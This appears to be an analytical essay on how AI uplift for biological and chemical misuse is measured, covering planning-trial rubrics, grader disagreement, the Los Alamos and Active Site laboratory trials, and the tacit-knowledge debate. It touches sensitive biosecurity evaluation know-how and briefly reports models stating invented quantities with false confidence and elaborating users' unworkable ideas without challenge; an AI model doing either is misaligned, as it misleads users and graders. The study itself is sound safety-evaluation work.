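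Suppose a rubric covers background research and practical problems. People without AI score 30 per cent on the research and 20 per cent on the practical problems. With AI, they score 90 per cent on the research and still 20 per cent on the practical problems. If research carries 80 per cent of the marks, the overall scores are 28 and 76 per cent, which gives an uplift ratio of 2.7. If research carries 20 per cent of the marks, the same plans score 22 and 34 per cent, and the ratio is 1.5.

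No experiment can show which weights are right. The second rubric is better if practical problems are what usually stops attackers, but people disagree about whether they are. Anthropic noted in 2025 that the experts it surveyed generally thought tacit knowledge was important, while some suspected that others overstated it as a barrier.

Rubrics can also reward thoroughness. In June 2026 Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on an automated task that involved designing virology work, slightly below the 0.81 of Mythos Preview. Anthropic explained that the newer model wrote shorter answers and often skipped small steps that the rubric rewarded, and it did not believe that the model had become less capable. That explanation is plausible, and it implies that longer answers can score higher without reflecting more ability. This is a problem for planning trials because chatbots make it easy to write at length,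 as OpenAI's participants did in 2024. An expert who omits obvious steps may score lower than a novice whose chatbot includes them.

### Partial credit and fatal errors

A weighted sum gives credit for every step that a plan gets right. A real procedure may depend on all of them. Imagine a plan for sailing across the Atlantic that covers the boat, the route, the weather and the crew perfectly but forgets drinking water. It might earn 90 per cent from an examiner, and the crew would still die. If each x is either 1 for a workable step or 0 for a fatal mistake, the plan succeeds as written only when

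x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ = 1

and a single zero is enough to make the product zero. This explains how people with Opus 4 could average 63 per cent although all their plans had critical failures.

The critical-failure gates in the Mythos Preview trial separate errors that only lose a few marks from errors that ruin the procedure. But the number of fatal errors still needs interpretation, because a protocol with two will fail, like one with seven, if someone follows it exactly as written. Anthropic's benchmark of fewer than 1.8 critical failures would still allow the typical protocol to contain one. The benchmark makes sense only if some people could find and repair the remaining errors.

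How much an improvement in a plan matters depends on how likely a person is to repair its fatal errors. Let r be the probability that the person repairs any one fatal error, and assume that the errors are independent. The person then repairs all k errors in a plan with probability rᵏ. The table shows how this probability changes when a model reduces the number of errors from seven to four, which is a slightly larger drop than the difference between the groups using Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

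| Chance of repairing each error | Plan with seven errors succeeds | Plan with four errors succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00001% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 90% | 48% | 66% |

Both plans are practically hopeless for a person who repairs few errors, but have a fair chance with a skilled person. Planning trials do not measure r, though they offer a hint, since participants had 16 hours to find their mistakes on paper and still left several in. At the bench they would at least notice that something had gone wrong, but they might not know what. According to Anthropic, red-teamers who tested Mythos 5.1 found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The people who most need a model's help may therefore be the least able to repair a plan it helped write.

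### Convincing plans and disagreeing graders

Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, which makes plans harder to grade. The chemists who tested Mythos 5 complained that it presented quantities with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, interpolated them or invented them. Anthropic reports that the chemists could tell the difference only by working out the quantities again independently. A grader with many long plans may not have time to do that for every number. If some invented figures get through, the AI group's scores will be too high, because people working from ordinary sources have fewer convincing invented figures to include.

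Participants face the same difficulty while writing. In the catastrophic scenario trial for Mythos Preview, graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. The added detail would count as uplift under a rubric that awards marks mainly for detail, but a good grader who looks for the underlying flaw would not count it.

However, good graders do not always agree. Anthropic's experts rate how much a model helps on a scale from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). When three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1, two gave it a 3 (comparable to a knowledgeable specialist) and the third gave it a 0, so the average of 2 matches none of their ratings. Each expert had worked with the model on their own scenarios, so part of the gap may reflect different conversations rather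 than different standards.

In a separate test in 2025, human experts graded models' answers to 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic concluded that the scores had low reliability because of the human grading. It published no figures on agreement between graders for the Opus 4 trial or the virology protocol trial a year later. These figures are simple to produce, since two people can grade the same plans independently.

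Random disagreement between graders makes a trial's result less precise. Consistent strictness or leniency is a bigger problem, because it changes the ratio between two groups' scores even when it affects both groups equally. If the groups score 20 and 50 per cent, the ratio is 2.5. A grader who gives everyone ten points more would reduce the ratio to 2 (30 and 60 per cent), and one who gives everyone ten points less would raise it to 4 (10 and 40 per cent). The difference is 30 points in all three cases, which is a good reason to report it as well as the ratio. If a company sets its thresholds as ratios, whether a result crosses them can depend on how strictly the plans were graded.

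*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment of the chemical and biological (CB) risk finding in Anthropic's September card, accepts the company's conclusion but objects to how much of it rests on subjective judgements. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to use more experts and to let independent assessors check its claims.

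Agreement among graders would not be enough to show validity, since they could all share a mistaken view of what makes a plan workable. It would be better evidence if the grades separated people known to have the relevant expertise from people who lack it. Anthropic offers something close to this for Mythos Preview. Biologists without a weapons background could not produce a plan free of critical shortcomings, whereas experts consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios. But the experts rated their own scenarios, while outside graders marked the biologists' plans. A fair comparison would require the same graders to mark both sets without knowing who wrote which.

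### The plan and the person who has to follow it

Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview alone on the virology protocol task five times, with additional software tools. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the 4.3 averaged by biologists who used the model. On this task, people with PhDs added little or nothing on average to what the model could write alone. A participant could have submitted the model's work after a quick read and received a respectable score.

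The grade is therefore weak evidence of whether the participant could carry out the plan. Anthropic emphasised that there would still be a significant gap between writing a protocol that earns full marks and executing it, because experts also find the procedure difficult.

Planning trials can also make people look less capable than they are. They require participants to plan every step in advance, but someone working on a real project can begin with a rough plan, see what fails and ask the model about it. A person who would score 40 per cent on a two-day plan might get much further in a year of trial and error. Participants in the Mythos 5.2 exercise also reported significant operational problems, some of which came from the software around the model, not the model. A determined user would have time to solve such problems.

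Graders can still reasonably judge some features of a plan on paper, such as whether it identifies the main stages, puts them in a workable order and avoids mistakes that the published literature already explains. A plan that fails on these points is likely to fail in practice unless someone corrects it, but passing shows only that the plan avoided the errors its graders knew to look for. Grading is harder when a model proposes something new, because graders have no published procedure to compare it with. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that it could not directly assess whether the biological designs Mythos 5 had produced would work, because it could not test them.

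## What do laboratory trials with harmless tasks measure?

In a laboratory trial, participants have to carry out a task successfully, such as keeping cells alive, and instruments measure the result. A confident mistake in a model's advice may impress someone grading a written plan, but it will not help participants complete the task. Researchers have published few such trials, and most have been very small or short.

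### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, and the other five to use the internet without AI. Each participant worked alone and had about three days to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the harmless protein from which the body makes insulin. The researchers supplied the materials and equipment, and anyone who failed could try once more.

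Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one in the control group. After the second attempts, the totals were four and three. If ChatGPT made no difference and the same four people would have finished on their first attempt anyway, a random split would still put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time. The results are consistent with uplift, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, but also with chance.

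Even this simple task relied on a proxy. Participants passed most stages if their bacteria grew overnight, but growth does not prove that the bacteria made the protein. When the researchers analysed the final samples, they could not confirm proinsulin for two of the seven people who had passed every stage, one in each group. That left three people with ChatGPT and two without it who had demonstrably completed the task.

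The researchers also made the groups harder to tell apart by helping people who got stuck. An expert gave them brief guidance before a second attempt. Four people in the control group had failed the first time, compared with two in the ChatGPT group, so most of this guidance went to the control group. The task was too easy to reveal much uplift, because most people could complete it without AI, at least with some help.

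Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that a good task is one that almost nobody can complete without AI and that represents what someone would do under a particular threat model (a description of an attacker's aims, skills and resources). They suspect that finding such a task would take an immense number of practice runs, so they suggest starting with a representative task and making it harder, for example with a time limit, missing supplies or mislabelled samples. This might separate the groups better, but the result would then depend partly on how well AI helps with obstacles that the researchers invented. The researchers would have to show that a real attacker would face similar obstacles.

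They also argue that people differ so much in aptitude and motivation that formal tests of statistical significance make little sense. They want researchers to use the trials to look for the mechanisms of uplift instead, by recording the mistakes participants make at each stage and how they interact with the model.

The researchers' best example comes from an earlier phase of the project, when volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that handled speech and video. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, though users complained that its long answers slowed them down. This gave the researchers the idea that models could refuse, as a safeguard, to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

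Close observation can show how a model helps or misleads someone, which a success rate cannot. But it is a poor way to measure the size of the overall effect, which companies such as Anthropic use to set thresholds. Romero-Severson and colleagues reply that nobody currently uses these studies for simple "go/no-go" decisions. They would like a few large trials to establish where uplift occurs, so that researchers can build benchmarks around those points and run them on each new model. Such benchmarks would be better grounded than most existing ones, but only for the kind of work the trials covered.

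### The Active Site trial

Active Site designed its trial for the kind of statistical test that the Los Alamos team distrusts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) over eight weeks. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

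The trial had five tasks. The first was micropipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid). The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. Together, these three model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The last task was RNA quantification (measuring how much of a particular genetic molecule a sample contains).

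The organisers told participants what to achieve and gave them safety training, but participants had to find their own methods, learn to use the equipment and choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The 77 people in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in August, when the trial was more than half over, so the results describe a changing set of mid-2025 models. As in many planning trials, the models ran without some safeguards, namely the classifiers that detect and block dangerous conversations. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked.

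An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to the groups. Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two couriers collected samples labelled with codes, and the team mixed samples from both groups before testing them. Active Site pre-registered the trial, recording its main outcome and planned analysis before participants started, which stopped the researchers from switching to a more striking outcome after seeing the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

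The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. This calculation included the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, whom the researchers counted as not completing the trial.

| Task | Success with AI | Success without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% |
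| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The uplift ratio is 0.79, but with so few successes its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. None of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant either.

Cell culture came closest, and the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without, a significant difference. However, AI may have affected who kept attending, for instance by making the work less discouraging, so this comparison lacks the full protection of random assignment.

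More than half the control group managed cell culture with no mentor and no AI. Hong and colleagues note that researchers had expected it to be difficult for novices, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, which people usually learn from a mentor.

People who did well on one task also tended to do well on others. In the control group, 14 people succeeded at molecular cloning and nine at virus production. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the other, one or two people would have succeeded at both, but at least five did. In the AI group, 12 succeeded at cloning and 14 at virus production. Two would have succeeded at both if the tasks were unrelated, but at least four did. The main result therefore depends on a few unusually capable or persistent people, and it partly reflects how many of them random assignment placed in each group.

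### Progress through the steps

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also looked at how far everyone got. They divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed every step except the final one of molecular cloning. Using a statistical model, they estimated a probability of 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task, that AI access helped people get further.

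A lead on 21 out of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent tests. Someone who never starts a task counts against their group at every later step, so an early lead tends to persist. Several of the early steps also measure activity more than skill. For example, participants completed one by reporting that they had started, and another by requesting materials, whether or not these were the right ones.

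Even the steps meant to show skill may have been scored too generously. In a later study of the trial's records, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that only 29 of the 56 AI users credited with requesting the correct materials for cloning went on to use a workable combination and method.

Active Site had also pre-registered an intermediate milestone for each task. The AI group did better on the milestones for cell culture (75.3 per cent against 64.5), molecular cloning (28.6 against 23.7) and RNA quantification (18.2 against 9.2), but the groups were almost level on virus production (13.0 against 13.2). More AI users succeeded at virus production than reached its milestone. This was possible because the milestone measured a different property of the sample from the one that determined success, and Active Site had lowered the threshold for success.

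Partial progress matters if people who get further are more likely to finish eventually. Hong and colleagues think this is plausible, but an eight-week trial cannot confirm it. The AI group was ahead on the steps of molecular cloning, for example, but did not finish more work.

### How the tasks differed from a real attempt

Hong and colleagues warn against concluding from the trial that participants could set up a working laboratory or carry out a whole project. The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. But making a task easier for everyone does not necessarily make AI look more useful.

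When a project requires success at every step, the overall uplift ratio is the product of the ratios for the steps:

U = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

Here u₁ is the AI group's chance of passing the first step divided by the control group's. Each later ratio is calculated the same way, using only people who passed the earlier steps. A trial can measure the ratios only for the steps it includes.

Suppose 5 per cent of the control group and 15 per cent of the AI group complete a trial. The ratio is 3 and the difference is 10 percentage points. If the trial left out steps that only one person in ten could pass, with or without AI, the success rates for the whole task would be 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. The ratio would still be 3, but the difference would shrink to 1 percentage point.

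If AI also helps with the steps a trial leaves out, the trial understates how much AI multiplies the overall chance of success. For example, a model that multiplied the chance of passing each of ten steps by 1.1 would multiply the chance of passing all ten by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A trial of three of those steps would find a ratio of only about 1.3.

The table shows the likely effect of each difference between the Active Site trial and a real attempt.

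| Feature of the trial | Effect on success in both groups | Effect on how useful AI looks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless virus | Raises it | Unknown |
| Equipped laboratory | Raises it | Probably more useful in percentage points, unknown as a ratio |
| No acquisition of materials | Raises it | Probably more useful in percentage points, unknown as a ratio |
| Separate tasks | Raises it | Unknown |
| Simplified tasks | Raises it | Unknown |
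| Fixed hours | Lowers it | More useful on cell culture, possibly less useful on harder tasks |
| No outside help | Lowers it | Probably more useful |
| Amended success thresholds | Raises it | Unknown |

Participants produced adeno-associated virus, which cannot replicate on its own. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes this virus as generally simpler to build than influenza. AI might help more with a virus that is harder to build, because there is more to learn, or less, because its advice is more likely to be wrong.

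The best available evidence on how the harmless tasks relate to dangerous ones is a survey of opinion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). Most thought success in the trial was strongly correlated with the ability to build an influenza virus.

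They saw a weaker link to actual outbreaks. The researchers asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent of the AI group and 5 per cent of the control group completed the core tasks. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. The link is weaker partly because the definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which can happen without a novice using a chatbot.

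These judgements deserve some caution, because the same people predicted the trial's results poorly. Their median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists, who presumably knew the work best, made the least accurate forecast, at 40 per cent.

**The laboratory and materials.** Participants had to work out which supplies they needed, but they did not have to obtain them, install equipment or avoid attracting attention. Ho and Berg had warned that a ready-made laboratory could make a trial overstate uplift. The trial probably does overstate how many more people would succeed with AI, since many novices would never get as far as a working laboratory. The ratio of success rates with and without AI could be too high or too low, because AI might also help people plan and set up a laboratory, which the trial did not test.

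**Separate and simplified tasks.** Active Site kept the tasks biologically unconnected for safety, so nobody had to use the product of one task in the next. It supplied the DNA for virus production, so a cloning mistake could not affect that task. In a real project, mistakes carry forward and would do more harm to the group that made more of them. AI users might make fewer mistakes because they get good advice, or more because they trust bad advice.

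Active Site also simplified some tasks, particularly molecular cloning. Harder versions might have given AI more opportunities to help or to make mistakes.

Separate tasks do let researchers see where people fail. The Los Alamos team recommends letting participants attempt each stage even if they failed the one before. But this makes a trial less like a real attempt, in which failure at an early stage may end the project.

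Participants worked fixed hours, four a day for five days a week, and could not study the tasks at home. A deadline favours whichever group works faster. AI users completed cell culture sooner, so with more time some of the control group might have caught up. On the harder tasks, AI users were ahead in the early steps, and extra time might have helped them finish.

Active Site prevented participants from asking outsiders for help by blocking email and messaging and letting them read online forums but not post questions. This rule probably made AI look more useful than it would be to someone with a knowledgeable friend to ask, though it may be realistic for an attacker who works alone and keeps the project secret.

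**Amended thresholds.** On the second day, Active Site introduced an easier standard for moving on from micropipetting, because few people had met the original one. Anyone who had not met the easier standard by the tenth day could move on anyway. Before anyone submitted a cloning sample, the team reduced the amount of DNA required in the samples to match what the supplied kit could produce. After the trial ended, it cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original amount. Participants had received only small quantities of starting material, and the team based the new threshold on what the organisation's own staff could achieve.

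The team made all these changes before learning which participants had used AI, so it could not have chosen thresholds that favoured one group. The new thresholds could still be wrong, because people have to decide how much virus in a sample counts as success. Under the final threshold, participants succeeded if they did about as well as trained staff could with the same limited supplies. That is a sensible test of laboratory skill, but passing it does not establish that someone could produce enough of a dangerous virus to cause harm.

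### Routes that nobody tested

Even a perfect imitation of one project would leave out other ways of causing harm. Suppose that a person could attempt any of m routes and chooses the one with the best chance of success:

P = max(P₁, P₂, …, Pₘ)

If AI leaves the chance of success on the tested route at 5 per cent but raises it on an untested route from 1 to 20 per cent, the person's best chance rises from 5 to 20 per cent. A trial of the tested route would measure no uplift. A trial can also overstate uplift. If AI raises the chance on the tested route from 1 to 10 per cent when another route already offers 30 per cent, the trial would measure a tenfold uplift, although the person's best chance would still be 30 per cent.

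The formula assumes that people know which route is best. Novices may not, so AI could also increase the danger by helping them choose. A trial that assigns everyone the same task cannot measure this effect.

Paskov and colleagues classify incomplete coverage of pathways as a threat to construct validity, because the outcome then represents only part of the ability that decision-makers care about. One expert they interviewed said that researchers have to restrict the pathways "in order to be able to study anything at all", and that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on others. Paskov and colleagues consider such restrictions defensible if researchers state them clearly and match them to the question they want to answer.

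The untested routes might be easier than the one Active Site modelled. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay published by SecureBio in October 2026, that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. They note that many students and amateurs learn such skills, often within weeks. The control group's success at cell culture supports the claim that novices can learn some of these skills quickly, but it does not show that the skills are enough to cause serious harm. Many of the students also had teachers and working laboratories.

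Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes for METR that the trial directly addressed only one threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't do. Other routes might be harder but more dangerous, such as a team of experts using AI to design something new. Trials of expert teams would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when nobody has done the work before.

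Righetti still thinks the trial offers useful insights about many threat models, partly because AI models that score well on benchmarks in one field tend to score well in others. If a model's abilities are closely related, a weak effect in one area is some evidence of a weak effect in another. But this argument relies on benchmarks to extend the trial's result to untested routes, and the trial gave reason to doubt that benchmark scores predict what novices can do in a laboratory.

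## Why did AI help novices so little in the largest laboratory trial?

Active Site recorded how many people in each group completed the tasks, which shows how much difference AI made but not why most people failed. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives a similar example from biochemistry. If treated cells contain less of a protein than untreated ones, they may be making less of it or breaking it down faster, and you can't determine which by measuring only the amount.

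According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some people took the trial's weak effect as confirmation that tacit knowledge matters, while others thought the mid-2025 models were not good enough. A third possibility is that the models could have helped but participants did not know how to use them.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If novices failed because text cannot teach manual skill, a better chatbot would change little. If they failed because the models gave wrong answers, newer models could produce a much larger effect. If they used the models badly, people with more practice using them might have gained more.

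### How participants used the models

Before random assignment, all participants took a four-hour course on using language models, which covered writing prompts, working with images and dealing with invented answers. The AI group then wrote an average of 23 prompts a day. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) over the eight weeks. Forty per cent of the group never uploaded an image. Righetti, writing for METR, thinks images may help in working out why an experiment has failed, but says more data is needed to know.

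Hong and colleagues checked whether heavier users did better at cell culture and found no significant link. The odds ratio was 1.39 for the amount of text (95 per cent confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for the number of images (0.59 to 1.52). These intervals are wide enough to include a sizeable benefit. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and those who were stuck may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. Hong and colleagues suggest that using a model well may require more skill than participants had developed. That is plausible, but the same result would appear if the models could offer little help.

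Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The AI group ranked it above each individual model, but it may not have been more useful than all the models combined. Hong and colleagues think a demonstration may convey sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text does.

Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Because the groups reported similar effort and frustration, Hong and colleagues attribute the AI users' disappointment to the models' limitations rather than to the difficulty of the tasks. But AI users could not see how they would have done without AI, so no individual user could have noticed that the AI group was completing cell culture sooner on average.

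Experts write benchmark questions in technical language that novices may not know, so a high score can overstate how much a model would help novices. According to METR, a trial measures the combined effect of what a model can do and how well participants can use it. The result could therefore understate how much the same model could help people who have had months to learn or have better tools built around it.

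### Wrong advice in the cloning task

The clearest evidence about the models' mistakes comes from the molecular cloning task. Before the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. This step needs no manual skill, so a chatbot should be well suited to it.

Hong and colleagues found that the models could give participants step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users requested materials sooner than the control group but were about equally likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said in the news article *Bio hazards* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

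A wrong answer loses one mark on a benchmark, but in a laboratory it can leave someone working for days on something that cannot succeed. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), an essay about the Los Alamos pilot, adds that confident errors may also lead people to improvise unsafely.

Active Site's original scoring made the models' mistakes look unimportant. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for cloning, and Active Site scored 56 of them as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, so 44 people appeared to have chosen correctly and then failed at the lab work.

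In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a closer analysis of participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct, and had then used the wrong ones. The team rescored participants on the pieces and method they used in their last attempt.

| What happened to the 77 AI users | Original scoring | Rescored from notebooks |
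|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose the wrong pieces | 4 | 27 |
| Chose the right pieces but the wrong method | Not separated | 4 |
| Made a workable choice but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Overall success among the 60 people who requested materials is 20 per cent under either scoring. It is the product of the share who chose correctly and the share of those who then succeeded:

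Original scoring: 56/60 × 12/56 = 93% × 21% = 20%

Rescored: 29/60 × 12/29 = 48% × 41% = 20%

The apparent success rate for the hands-on work therefore almost doubles, from 21 to 41 per cent. Under the original scoring, nearly all the difficulty seemed to be in the laboratory, but after the rescoring, wrong choices account for 31 failures and the hands-on work for 17.

Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the hands-on rate "could be as high as 41%", because nobody knows how the other 31 people would have done with a workable choice. The figure comes from the 29 people who had already got a difficult decision right, and such people may also be more careful or persistent at the bench. If so, the others would have succeeded less often.

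Scoring the last attempt may also make the rate too high. Someone who chose correctly at first, failed at the bench and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as having chosen wrongly. But people who found the right choice late had little time to practise the laboratory work, which would make the rate too low. The sample is small, and even if it were random, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 26 to 59 per cent.

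The uncertainty matters for estimates of what better advice could have achieved. Let s be the chance that each of the other 31 people would have succeeded with a workable choice. The expected number of successes in the AI group is then

12 + 31s

If s is zero, the total stays at 12. If s is 41 per cent, the total rises to about 25, or 32 per cent of the AI group. In the control group, 18 per cent succeeded. Correct advice could therefore have made no difference or produced a substantial uplift on this task.

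These figures describe only the AI group, but uplift is the difference between that group and the control group. The control group had to make the same choices using internet searches, so wrong advice explains the lack of uplift only if the control group chose about as well. The two groups made correct requests at similar rates, which suggests that it did, but the rescoring showed that a correct request did not guarantee a correct choice.

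A poor prompt may also have led to a wrong choice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do. An expert might have got the right answer from the same model that misled a novice, so blaming each failure entirely on the model or entirely on the user would be artificial.

The 2026 models also no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the team found in the transcripts. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. The better advice is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models, but it doesn't show what novices would achieve with it.

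*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests models' cloning plans in a simulator, has a similar limitation. It does not directly measure whether models improve results in the laboratory, and the simulator cannot reproduce every variation in materials and handling. The simulator also reports only the first error that would block a procedure, so researchers cannot tell whether the later steps would have worked. Researchers likewise learn little about the laboratory skill of the 31 people who failed because they made unworkable choices.

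### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Even if better advice fixes the choice of materials, novices still have to do the laboratory work. How much that hinders them depends partly on what people mean by tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek and to Michael Polanyi. Hayek wrote about the local understanding that buyers and sellers cannot fully put into words, and Polanyi argued that science relies on learned practices as well as explicit methods.

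Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier. Her main evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme. Staff at a production site took five years to produce an anthrax weapon, even though the institute that designed it had given them extensive protocols and samples. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three of the five years.

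Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that analysts are wrong to reduce tacit knowledge to tips that someone could write down. Some of it is habits that skilled people do not know they have. Some is spread across a team, so that no member has all of it, and some depends on how an organisation arranges its work. AI can supply instructions but not these kinds of knowledge, and users without the relevant background cannot judge whether the instructions are right.

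Olvera makes a similar case about everyday laboratory work in *Tacit Knowledge*. She compares this work to plumbing or surgery because people learn it by watching someone else. A protocol may include an instruction to handle a sample gently, but how gently depends on the material and the equipment. She also cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had an estimated $1 billion and a team of specialists but harmed nobody when it tried to spread anthrax. One reader with experience of handling DNA replied that most such work needs only basic coordination and that the cult was unusually incompetent.

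On the other side, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. It proposes breaking this knowledge down into separate abilities and asking which a model could explain in words. Its main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb without formal scientific training by learning from online sources and solving unexpected problems.

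Brent and McKelvey also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a procedure for producing a virus. The dispute is about whether accurate guidance leads to successful work, and historical cases cannot settle it either. Breivik's case shows that a determined amateur can master some difficult procedures, but we don't know from it how many others tried and failed. Aum Shinrikyo's failure shows that money and qualifications do not guarantee success, but a single case cannot tell us how likely the next group is to fail.

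Jia and colleagues accept that some expertise takes years to acquire, but deny that all laboratory skill does. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Following a whole procedure reliably and recognising common failures take weeks to months, adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years. They think the important question is which of these skills a dangerous project requires.

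Much of the disagreement is therefore about which task to consider. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has in mind a whole weapons programme, including large-scale production and delivery, while Jia and colleagues consider the simplest way to cause harm. Both could be right about the skills their own example requires.

The trial's results don't fit a simple claim that manual skill was the main obstacle, or a claim that it hardly mattered. If AI could not help with hands-on work, it should have helped least with cell culture, which depends heavily on technique and visual judgement, and most with cloning, where the first step is worked out on paper. Instead, AI users did better than the control group on cell culture and slightly worse on cloning, though neither difference was statistically significant. Active Site lists help with tasks involving tacit knowledge among the signs of a modest benefit.

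The popularity of YouTube is also hard to interpret. It supports the idea that text teaches physical skills poorly, but people can watch a video without a mentor. A skill that novices can learn from videos is a much weaker barrier than one that requires years of working beside an expert.

Still, 17 of the 29 people who made a workable choice in cloning failed. Some may have lacked manual skill, but others may have received bad advice about later steps or run out of time, so even these failures do not measure tacit knowledge alone.

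Machines could make some manual skills unnecessary. In *ABC-Bench*, a language model wrote programs for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. The model corrected its programming errors when shown the error messages, and all three experiments succeeded. Written instructions were enough to replace manual skill in that procedure, but the researchers already had a suitable robot and a working laboratory. Olvera expects automation to absorb more tacit knowledge over time, but says that for now experts must calibrate each new procedure.

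A future trial could test the competing explanations by adding two groups. The first would receive written instructions that experts had checked. If its members did much better than ordinary AI users, bad or poorly elicited advice would be a major cause of failure. If they did no better, the obstacle would probably be carrying out the work. The second group would use the same models as the ordinary AI users but receive several weeks of training in how to question them. Comparing those two groups would show how much help the untrained users had missed.

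## How much can a small trial rule out?

Adding groups to a trial means recruiting more people, and most uplift trials are already too small to give precise answers. People often confuse this imprecision with measuring the wrong thing. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether her patients are getting fitter. If she times them over a mile with an unreliable stopwatch, she measures something close to fitness with a large random error, which she can reduce by timing more patients. An excellent scale would give her precise weights, but weighing more patients would not make weight a better measure of fitness.

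If the difference d that a trial observes includes a chance error e, the change in a person's real ability to cause harm is

ΔD = a(d − e) + ΔR

Recruiting more people shrinks e, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about a (how much the measured outcome matters) or ΔR (the change in everything unmeasured).

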